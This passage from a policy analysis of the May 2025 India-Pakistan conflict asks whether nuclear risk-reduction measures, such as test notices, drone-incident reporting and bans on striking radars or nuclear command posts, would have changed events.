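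States with missiles in silos have the most to lose from waiting, and these are the states that keep their missiles ready to launch. Submarines can wait, but their warheads have to be on board, so a state cannot store those warheads separately. India may now be giving up separate storage for some warheads to gain the benefits of submarines. The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026) reports SIPRI's estimate that 12 Indian warheads may be deployed. That is a small share of its arsenal, but India is moving away from the separate storage that gave South Asia some extra time in a crisis.

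### What would have changed in May 2025?

Advance notice of cruise missile tests would have made almost no difference once the fighting began, because India and Pakistan were attacking each other with missiles, and states don't give three days' notice of attacks. Before 7 May, notice might have helped if either side had tested a cruise missile while the other was expecting a strike.

An agreement on drone incidents would have helped a little. Pakistan denied sending drones on the first two nights, and a duty to identify them would not have made it admit to a raid it wanted to hide. India could have sent photographs of wreckage through the army hotline, but Pakistan's commanders already knew whether they had launched the drones. A duty to report stray weapons would have been more useful if an Indian Harop did fall on the Kirana Hills. India would have had to call Pakistan that day, instead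 of leaving a retired general to describe the accident 15 months later. Pakistan might not have believed India, but it could have compared India's explanation with the wreckage.

India chose to strike Pakistani air-defence radars on 8 May partly because it could hit them without killing many people. A ban on attacking any radar might have led India to hold back, or to strike an air base two days earlier than it did. The ban would therefore have to cover only radars that warn of nuclear attack, but on a border where aircraft and missiles arrive within minutes, the same radar may serve both air defence and nuclear warning.

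A commitment not to strike nuclear command posts would have mattered most on the night of 9 May, but only if it covered the area around them. India hit Nur Khan airbase, more than a kilometre from the offices that run Pakistan's nuclear planning, and says it did not aim at those offices. A ban on striking the offices themselves would have allowed the attack. A ban on strikes within five kilometres of them would have prevented it if India had complied, but would also have put about 79 square kilometres, including a working air base, off limits. India would probably have refused unless Pakistan moved its military aircraft elsewhere. The wider ban would also have left the other bases unprotected. Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026) quotes SIPRI as saying that India struck air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles".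 To protect all of those, the two countries would have to agree on which bases had such roles, and Pakistan has good reasons not to tell India.
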